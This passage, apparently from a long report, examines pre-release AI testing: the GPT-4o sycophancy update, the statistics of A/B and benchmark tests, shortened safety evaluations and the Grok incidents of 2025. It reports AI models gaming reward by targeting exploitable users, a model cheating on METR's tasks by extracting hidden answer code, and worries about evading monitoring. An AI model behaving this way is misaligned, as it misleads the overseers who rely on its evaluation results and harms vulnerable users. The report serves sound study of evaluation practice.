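The source of the flattery matters less for a release decision. If users like flattery, they will favor a flattering candidate model in an A/B test, even if the flattery came from an earlier stage of training.

### Harm can come late or reach few people

Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may rate the conversation highly that evening and regret the decision six months later, long after an A/B test has ended.

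Counting return visits extends the measurement by days or weeks, but it still measures whether people like the product. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts or thumbs-up on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Early approval therefore helps predict usage, but usage can be a poor guide to well-being. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more. Either way, OpenAI could not assume that people who came back more often were better off.

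Serious harm may also fall on a small share of users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure quoted by Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The estimate gives a rough idea of how many people in that state are talking to ChatGPT, but it does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

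Suppose that 0.07% of users are at risk from an update and a developer tries it on 10,000 people. The trial will contain about seven of them:

10,000 × 0.0007 = 7

Even if all seven reported a terrible experience, their ratings would hardly change an average over 10,000 people. Counting serious cases directly would not help much either. If the update doubled the number of people in crisis, the developer might find 14 cases in the trial group and seven in a control group of the same size. Chance alone would often produce a gap of four or five between groups like these, so a gap of seven would not be convincing. Across ChatGPT's whole user base, the same doubling would mean another 560,000 people in crisis.

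The number of people at risk depends heavily on how "at risk" is defined. Mental health professionals told The New York Times that the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 people would include 500 to 1,500 of them, enough to study if the developer could identify them and knew what to look for.

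Vulnerable users may also approve of answers that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one experiment, only 2% of the users would reward a chatbot for encouraging behavior such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Models trained this way often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows that such training can produce this behavior, but not how often it does so in real products.

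Expert testers have a similar problem with rare faults. If a fault appears in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that a tester who reads *n* of them sees no example is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that shows in one conversation in 1,000, a tester who reads 300 has this chance of missing it:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰ = 0.74, or 74%

Ten testers who each read 300 different conversations would cover 3,000 in total and have only a 5% chance of missing the fault, assuming that the conversations resemble real use and that a tester would recognize the fault.

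Testers can usually find a fault with less work by choosing the right conversations than by reading more of them. Suppose the same fault appears in one in 20 conversations where the user wants to stop taking medication. A tester who holds 60 such conversations has about a 95% chance of seeing it, but they first have to suspect that medication is a weak point.

The flattery in the April update was not rare, but its most dangerous effects could have been too rare to show up in A/B tests or expert testing.

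### Test scores vary by chance

Offline evaluations also have a sampling problem, because a developer can test only some of the tasks that users might give a model. Suppose the current version would pass 60% of all such programming tasks and the new version would pass 57%. The sample may happen to favor either version. A drop of this size can matter, and Anthropic's original tests for a Claude Code change in April 2026 missed a 3% drop.

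Statisticians usually choose a sample size by setting two error rates. A 5% significance level means that if the versions are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the difference is real and as large as expected, the test will detect it 80% of the time. When each version gets its own independent set of tasks, the number of tasks needed per version is approximately:

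*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. With pass rates of 60% and 57%, this gives:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.2400 + 0.2451) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 4,200

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference makes the required number of tasks about four times as large. Detecting a drop of 1.5 points would take nearly 17,000 tasks per version.

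With only 500 tasks per version, the developer would detect the three-point drop about one time in six, and the worse version would score higher about as often. A report of "no significant regression" from a test this small is therefore weak evidence that the model has not become worse.

The developer can compare the two versions more reliably by giving both the same tasks, which is called paired testing. With separate sets, one version may score lower because it got harder tasks. With a shared set, only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails help show which is better. If *d* is the share of tasks with different results, detecting a three-point drop takes about 7.84 × (*d* − 0.0009) ÷ 0.0009 tasks.

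| Share of tasks with different results | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 860 |
| 20% | About 1,730 |
| 49%, as expected if the results are unrelated | About 4,200 |

In the first row, for example, 6.5% of the tasks are passed only by the old version and 3.5% only by the new one. Two versions of the same model usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so pairing can save a lot of work. Some noise remains because a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this noise.

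A/B tests need far larger samples when they measure something rare. Detecting a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14% of users, for example, would take about 34,000 people in each group. Meta's trial had a million prompts per version, but users gave hearts to only about one message in 1,000, so the measured 9.7% increase was compatible with a true increase of anywhere from about 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treated every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

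Running many tests also creates false alarms. If a developer compares two equally good versions on 200 measures at the 5% level, about ten will show a significant difference by chance. Staff who know this learn to discount an occasional bad score, and may then dismiss one that reflects a real problem.

### When should expert judgment outweigh the numbers?

A larger A/B test would have measured more precisely how much people liked HH, but it would not have shown whether they liked it because it was useful or because it flattered them. Good results were likely in either case, so OpenAI could not use them to answer the testers' objection.

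This is the main reason to listen to experts, who can notice an unmeasured fault even when it raises the scores. Researchers at Meta compared replies by hand and saw that the model had become bubbly and kept saying goodbye. Only a researcher who already suspected that problem would have counted the word "bye" in advance. Lambert quotes a maxim from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." Bezos explains that the data are usually accurate but measure the wrong thing.

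But OpenAI has not said how often its testers' doubts have turned out to be justified. People remember the April update because the testers were right, whereas nobody writes a postmortem when a company ignores an objection and the release goes well. Lambert also points out that slightly odd models are common and that it is hard to tell what is wrong with them. Some objections are matters of taste, and staff at AI companies may be poor judges of what ordinary users will experience because they often use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model.

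An invented record shows how false alarms affect the decision. Suppose a company has prepared 50 updates, of which five would harm users.

| | Harmful updates | Good updates |
|---|---|---|
| Testers object | 4 | 9 |
| Testers do not object | 1 | 36 |

These testers are quite good: they catch four of the five harmful updates and accept 80% of the good ones. But only four of their 13 objections, or 31%, are correct. If every objection stopped an update permanently, the company would lose nine good updates to avoid four bad ones. Without the testers, though, it would know only that each update had a 10% chance of being harmful. An update is about three times as likely to be harmful when the testers object, which easily justifies a week of further investigation.

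Evidence on how well experts predict harm to real users is sparse and mostly anecdotal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020 Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Reporters sought out this apparently prescient warning after the harm had occurred, so it is weak evidence of how well experts predict harm.

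Another warning was partly wrong, because it pointed to a real subject for research but to the wrong cause. When outside testers tried ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode in 2024, they thanked it more often than they had thanked the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. This concerned OpenAI enough to study users' emotional well-being in the month-long trial with 981 people. In that trial, voice mode made no difference, but heavy use of any kind was associated with worse outcomes.

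Expert testers' judgment therefore deserves the most weight when the suspected fault could itself improve the metrics, and when several testers independently describe the same fault and can show examples. It deserves less weight when a tester only dislikes a style, since users are better judges of what they enjoy. In either case, the company can ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them and build a test from those.

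Experts can also grade answers against a written standard, which makes their judgments easier to compare and check. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reports results from tests that independent mental health clinicians graded. Their grades show whether an answer met the standard, but researchers would have to follow real users over time to find out whether it helped them.

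### Measuring sycophancy before release

Yang and colleagues used three published benchmarks, covering pushback, opinions and personal advice, that a developer could also run on a candidate model. Sharma and colleagues had earlier designed a test of the feedback a model gives on a user's work.

| Kind of test | What the tester does | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Pushback | Asks a factual question, then disputes the correct answer with increasingly forceful arguments | The model switches to a wrong answer |
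| Opinions | Describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions | The model picks the user's position |
| Feedback | Asks for comments on the same poem or argument, saying in one prompt that the user likes it and in another that they dislike it | The comments become more positive or negative to match |
| Personal advice | Submits a dilemma, often one where Reddit users judged the writer to be in the wrong | The model validates the writer, avoids clear guidance or accepts a doubtful premise |

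There are thousands of answers, so another language model usually grades them. Scores from different tests are not interchangeable. SmolLM3, a finished model that Yang and colleagues examined, scored 43% on pushback and 92% on opinions. A developer learns more by comparing the old and new versions on the same test than by checking whether a single score is high.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may change its answer in the pushback test because the user's claim strongly influences it or because it held its original answer weakly. The second reason has more to do with uncertainty than with flattery.

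A more serious weakness of personal advice tests is that they can mistake tact for sycophancy. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, studied replies to Reddit users who were in the wrong. They measured how receptive each reply was, or how well it acknowledged the other person's view, whether or not it agreed. Replies with higher sycophancy scores were also more receptive, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then had a language model rewrite human replies more tactfully. The rewritten replies kept the original verdict 97.9% of the time, but their sycophancy scores rose sharply.

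In a further experiment, 200 participants preferred the tactful versions, rating them 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale for human replies but only 0.13 points higher for replies from AI models. Training a model to lower its score on such a test might therefore make it curt without making it more honest, and using the score to block releases might hold back a model for being polite.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having their automated grader first judge whether the user's claim is valid. The grader then flags a reply only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed challenging. Its judgments matched those of the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 examples. However, the method depends on the grader's ability to tell who is right, which is difficult when a user gives only one side of a quarrel.

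## Was OpenAI's testing time cut?

OpenAI shortened some of its safety tests and has largely admitted this. But the reports of shortened testing mostly concern checks for dangerous capabilities in new models. Neither OpenAI's postmortem nor the New York Times investigation suggests that the company cut short its review of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, although haste may have contributed less directly to that failure.

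### Months for GPT-4, days for o3

The best-known report of shortened testing appeared in the Financial Times on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI finished rolling out the update. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces most of the article. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the reporter, Cristina Criddle, that it had become less thorough, and that staff and outside groups now had just days to evaluate a new model. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI launched the following week, had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its launch in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. A week of testing might have missed them, though a larger or better-equipped team might have found them sooner.

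The sources also criticized what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to training special versions of its models on data from fields such as virology, to find out how much they could help a determined attacker, but it had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that the safety report for o3-mini, a newer model, gave such a result only for GPT-4o. Within days of the article, OpenAI published a new version of its rules for testing catastrophic risks. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but said that it quietly dropped the commitment to this training.

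OpenAI ran some safety tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete. A former OpenAI technical staff member called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

OpenAI said that automated tests and other efficiencies had reduced the time it needed for testing, and that it tested models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson later suggested to Obsolete that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". Both sides agree that testing took less time, but they disagree about whether it had become worse.

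Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and articles in other outlets repeated the story without adding sources of their own. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* went further, saying that according to some researchers, OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. The original article made a narrower complaint about one expensive kind of test. OpenAI's system card for o3 reports that the company assessed the model's biological and chemical capabilities, and that government institutes in the United States and Britain had early access to do the same.

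### GPT-4o's first launch

The Washington Post had reported similar time pressure in July 2024, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal. Three people said that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure so that GPT-4o could launch on a date in May that the company's leaders had set. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The procedure came from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for checking whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

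A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week had been enough. In April, the team had anticipated the problem. It held dry runs and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

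The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed, but it gave no protection against dangers that would take more than a week to find. The team had also warned the advisers who review the results that they would have little time. Even the unhappy employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI had promoted the procedure as rigorous and then treated it as an afterthought.

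The single week covered the preparedness evaluations, and other testing had started much earlier. According to GPT-4o's system card, which the blogger miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, red teamers had access to various versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. That gave them about ten weeks before the launch on May 13, and some red teaming took place after it. OpenAI had held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue its safety work, which may explain part of the later testing.

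### Allegations, testimony and a verdict

People suing OpenAI over harms they attribute to GPT-4o have made this schedule part of their case. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, alleged in August 2025 that Altman moved up the launch to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI did "a week of testing instead of months of testing". The Tech Justice Law Project said in a press release about further lawsuits that OpenAI shortened the testing on purpose, to beat Google's Gemini to market.

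Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), both from June, make the same allegation in nearly identical words. Both quote an employee on the launch party, but the quotation comes from The Washington Post's anonymous source, so the complaints do not provide a second witness on that point. They also allege that Altman "personally overruled his safety team", which the newspaper did not report. It described employees complaining about a date set by "OpenAI's leaders", while the preparedness representative said that his team had the full support of top executives. The article did not state how long the evaluations would have taken without the deadline. Internal schedules and messages could show whether OpenAI abandoned a plan for months of testing.

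Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer when GPT-4o launched, testified under oath that Altman had falsely told her a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board. Her video deposition was shown in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Altman had attributed the decision to the legal department. Murati's testimony does not concern how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

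The jury sided with OpenAI at trial. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the verdict was only advisory, but that the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a commercial company, so the outcome does not show whether Murati's account was accurate or whether OpenAI tested its models properly.

### How long outside evaluators had

Outside evaluators have published figures that are easier to check than anonymous recollections. The most regular source is METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own and whether this could lead to catastrophe. Other sources include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

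The table uses miclchen's list of published access times. An AI model did most of the research for that list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. Several entries match other documents, including METR's note on GPT-4.5 and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which gives the same starting date for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Access or working time |
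|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
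| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. Either figure means that METR was not among the testers who had less than a week with the model.

All these periods are far shorter than GPT-4's six months, but they do not show a steady decline since then. METR had six days with o1-preview and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later, while the UK institute's time with Claude models fell from eight days to three working days in under three months. Many developers don't disclose access times, so the table may not be typical of the industry.

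The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of serious risks. Only GPT-5's testing came close to that. METR first received a version of the model on July 10, 20 business days before its release on August 7, but it is unclear whether METR kept its access until then.

### What the evaluators could not test

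Short access limited some of this work. METR wrote that it tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected more effort to bring out better performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time.

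An evaluator can also lose much of its time when the model changes. According to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming, METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. OpenAI told METR on November 11 that the second checkpoint was the final one, then said on November 12 that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. The evaluation officially took two weeks, but METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14, two days after learning of the bug.

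The same report lists subjects METR did not assess, including the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend), persuasive abilities and possible misuse. METR had considered whether the model might sabotage work inside OpenAI, but thought a convincing answer could require much closer collaboration with the company.

More testing time would not solve every problem. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning how long a task takes a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours with it counted as success, and 71 hours with those attempts discarded, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours for the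 last figure. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Running the same tests for longer would have produced more cheating to interpret, so METR needed tasks that are harder to cheat on.

METR also worried that future models might learn to evade OpenAI's monitoring. It wrote that evaluators cannot rule this out by testing a finished model before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. By then METR had begun to assess developers' risks periodically in addition to testing individual models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since let some outside evaluators work inside their companies.

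Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but it also says the public should not treat these evaluations as formal oversight.

### Competition and release dates

The Financial Times' sources blamed the shortened tests on competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. According to The Washington Post, William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, had earlier described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. These accounts agree and come from people who saw the work, but several of them had left OpenAI or were unhappy with it.

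Companies have also released models without the usual safety reports. In April 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model", meaning not among the most capable. By the middle of that month, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro but had not published a safety report for it. Obsolete presents both as signs that companies were cutting corners. However, a missing report is weaker evidence than a missing test, because a company may test a model and publish nothing, or publish late, as OpenAI did when it released its research tool Deep Research weeks before the safety report.

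Even under competition, a launch date can evidently move when the reason is serious and public enough. In August 2026, OpenAI postponed the release of its Astra model and said it was working to strengthen its security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By then its systems had hacked other companies, and 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it might have broken the law. A tester whose only evidence is a feeling that a model's tone is odd would probably find it harder to delay a launch.

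### Can automation replace the lost months?

OpenAI's argument that automation saves time is reasonable for many tests. Software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. METR also saved time by using a monitor based on GPT-5 to search 385 test runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating. The monitor flagged 27 runs, so METR's staff had to read only 7% of the total, and they confirmed cheating in 14. When METR tried the monitor on earlier cheating by other models, it caught 95% of the known examples. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also credits AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with helping to establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

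But METR could check that monitor only against cheating that METR had already recognized. The tester who found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 after two months was presumably exploring, and automation helps less with that or with the hands-on testing that produced the only warning about the April update. A fair comparison of OpenAI's old and new procedures would count the serious faults that each one found or missed. Neither OpenAI nor the Financial Times gave such a count, and the shorter schedule and the number of automated tests are not enough to show whether testing got worse.

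### Did haste cause the April 2025 failure?

The Financial Times report and the GPT-4o rollback concerned different kinds of testing, though people often connect them because they happened in the same month. The report was about testing whether powerful new models could help someone build a weapon or launch a cyberattack, or could escape human control. The April update was the latest in a series of changes to an existing model's personality and helpfulness, and OpenAI used different people, tests and standards to approve such changes.

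OpenAI drew the same distinction in its postmortem, saying that it had extensive tests for the severe risks it knew about, but that real-world use helped it spot subtler problems, such as changes in tone. OpenAI therefore relied partly on users to find this kind of fault after release, and would have done so on a slower schedule too.

The compressed week in May 2024 is an even less likely cause. OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o several times since then, and it traced the excessive flattery to changes in the April update. The plaintiffs argue that GPT-4o was sycophantic from the start. If so, the launch schedule may matter to their cases, but it would not explain why the April version was worse than the one before it.

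A better argument for a connection is that OpenAI was already developing tests for sycophancy when it released the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it later concluded that it had to speed up that work. OpenAI could have finished a test before deciding whether to release the update. In that sense it released the update too early, although a bad score might not have stopped the release.

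The two-day rollout is the clearest documented example of haste. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of its 500 million weekly users and waited over the weekend, about 25 million people would have had the new model, and the other 475 million would have kept the old one. Those 25 million would surely have been enough to produce the same embarrassing screenshots. Waiting would have delayed the full release by a few days and limited the exposure, but it would not have corrected the judgment that the model was fit to release.

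Competition may also have affected what OpenAI wanted from an update. A company that fears losing users has a reason to favor the version they return to most often, and HH did well on that measure. Clearer evidence of this pressure comes from six months later, in October 2025, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to four employees, Turley said that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. Turley's message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

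## What went wrong with Grok's updates?

xAI attributed Grok's worst failures of 2025 to changes staff made to the instructions and code around the model while the service was live. An employee edited the system prompt without approval in February, and someone made another change in May that bypassed the company's review. In July, a code update brought back old instructions, and Grok began to praise Hitler.

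xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and the parent of the social network X. Anyone on X can tag the @grok account in a post and get a public reply. People can also talk to Grok privately, where its answers can differ a lot from those it posts on X.

| Incident in 2025 | What changed | How long it was live | Testing failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: Grok disregards sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump | System prompt | Unknown | Bypassed |
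| May: Grok brings up "white genocide" in unrelated replies | System prompt | Probably a few hours | Bypassed |
| July 7–8: Grok posts antisemitic replies | Code that adds instructions to the prompt | 16 hours | Unclear, probably bypassed or insensitive |
| Mid-July: Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions before giving its own | New model with web search | Up to six days | Unclear, probably missing or insensitive |

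### February 2025: one employee edits the prompt

In February, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and had it show its reasoning. The reasoning mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The instruction was in the system prompt, which xAI allowed users to see.

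Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Neither article includes the date the employee added it.

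This was a bypass because one person could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's agreement. A second person needed to decide whether xAI wanted Grok to ignore those sources. More testing would not have helped much, because the employee presumably intended that result and a test would only have confirmed that the edit worked.

Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because open prompts had let users find the problem. But users found the problem only after it had affected them, and only because the instruction was visible.

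Other influences on Grok were harder to see. When Nolan repeated the users' questions after the fix, Grok replied bluntly that Musk amplified disinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that by April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected further training or some other hidden control. Different search results could also have changed the answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about such controls.

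### May 2025: someone gets around the review

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the @grok account. Grok then began telling people about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, although there is no evidence that the country has sponsored or organized such killings. It did this whatever people had asked. One user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another about a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

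Grok's replies did not always endorse the claim. When asked about a baseball player's salary, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had rejected it. This is consistent with an instruction that made Grok raise the subject but did not fully control what it said.

Grok stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining itself late on Thursday, May 15. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes.

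This makes May the clearest bypass of the three. xAI had a check, and by its own account the change did not go through it. The company restored the earlier prompt and made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review.
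- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI did not name the person responsible or say what had happened to them. It also left open how they had defeated the review, which matters because someone else might use the same route. Grok's own explanations were no help. It told some users that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real, and told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. Chatbots often can't report accurately on how they work.

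It is also unclear whether the same edit caused a second problem. On May 15, Grok generated text questioning whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews and claiming that numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI blamed the unauthorized change, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. But The Decoder wrote on May 19 that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected.

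If xAI had already restored the prompt when Grok gave this answer, the unauthorized text could not have caused it directly, but the authorized text might have. The prompts that xAI published afterwards told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. An approved instruction to distrust mainstream sources could plausibly lead a model to distrust well-established history.

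### July 2025: old instructions return

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later, Grok was posting that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it recommended Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character.

xAI explained the fault on July 12 in a long thread, copied in full on a web page titled *Groks instructies*. It said that the cause lay in code "upstream" of the @grok account and had nothing to do with the language model itself. In xAI's account, the fault developed roughly as follows:

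1. Someone tags @grok in a post. Before the model can answer, software has to give it the post along with xAI's instructions.
2. At about 11 PM Pacific on July 7, xAI updated this software. The new version also added eleven old instructions that the company no longer meant to use.
3. Three of these turned out to matter most. They told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human in an engaging way.
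4. When a post was hateful, matching its tone produced a hateful reply. The old instructions led Grok to put engaging the user above its other rules, including those that should have made it refuse.
5. Hostile remarks earlier in a thread influenced later replies, so the conversation could get steadily worse.

If someone tagged Grok in a bitter joke about a rival team's fans, the old instructions would lead it to reply with an insult. That reply would become part of the thread, so Grok would have to match a more hostile context when the next person asked it to continue.

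xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and switched off @grok at about 3:13 PM, a little over 16 hours after the update. To find the cause, its engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the fault disappears. They then deleted the old instructions, reorganized the code and tested the repaired version on simulations of the posts and threads that had gone wrong.

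### Is xAI's explanation complete?

A day or so before the code update, xAI had also deliberately edited Grok's prompt. It instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a programmer who dates the edits to Monday, July 7, but other reports date them to the previous weekend.

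Lawler points out in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* that these edits were not the old instructions xAI later blamed. Still, the edits and the old instructions both encouraged Grok to offend, and both were presumably live on the night of July 7. xAI's thread does not mention the deliberate edits, but the company deleted the "politically incorrect" line after the incident, so someone there probably thought it was risky.

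xAI's ablations do not rule out that the deliberate edits contributed. Engineers could have separated the effects of the two changes by running the same posts through four versions of Grok: one with neither change, one with only the deliberate edits, one with only the old instructions, and one with both. If only the version with both praised Hitler, removing either change would stop it, so a test that removed only the old instructions would make them look like the whole cause. xAI has described its conclusions but not its experimental results, so outsiders can't tell whether the old instructions were enough on their own.

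Musk offered other explanations. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that he first said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and then blamed a "system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate it. On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, meaning the underlying language model (Maginative, 2025). On the same day, xAI said the fault was independent of that model. Both statements could be partly right, since the old instructions may have triggered hateful language that the model had learned in training, in which case a better-trained model might have resisted them.

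Several critics also doubted that a few lines of text could have had such a large effect. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely cause, but he was discussing the "politically incorrect" line and spoke before xAI published its explanation. In *No, Grok, No*, the AI commentator Zvi was confident that the same line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had retrained Grok. He also quoted an observer who noticed that a much larger prompt change two days earlier had removed warnings to be careful with X posts and search results.

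The best evidence for xAI's account is that the fault seems to have affected only the public bot. xAI says that no other service using its models had the problem, and Zvi, although skeptical, had heard the same about private Grok. If retraining had been the main cause, the private version would probably have behaved similarly, unless it ran a different model.

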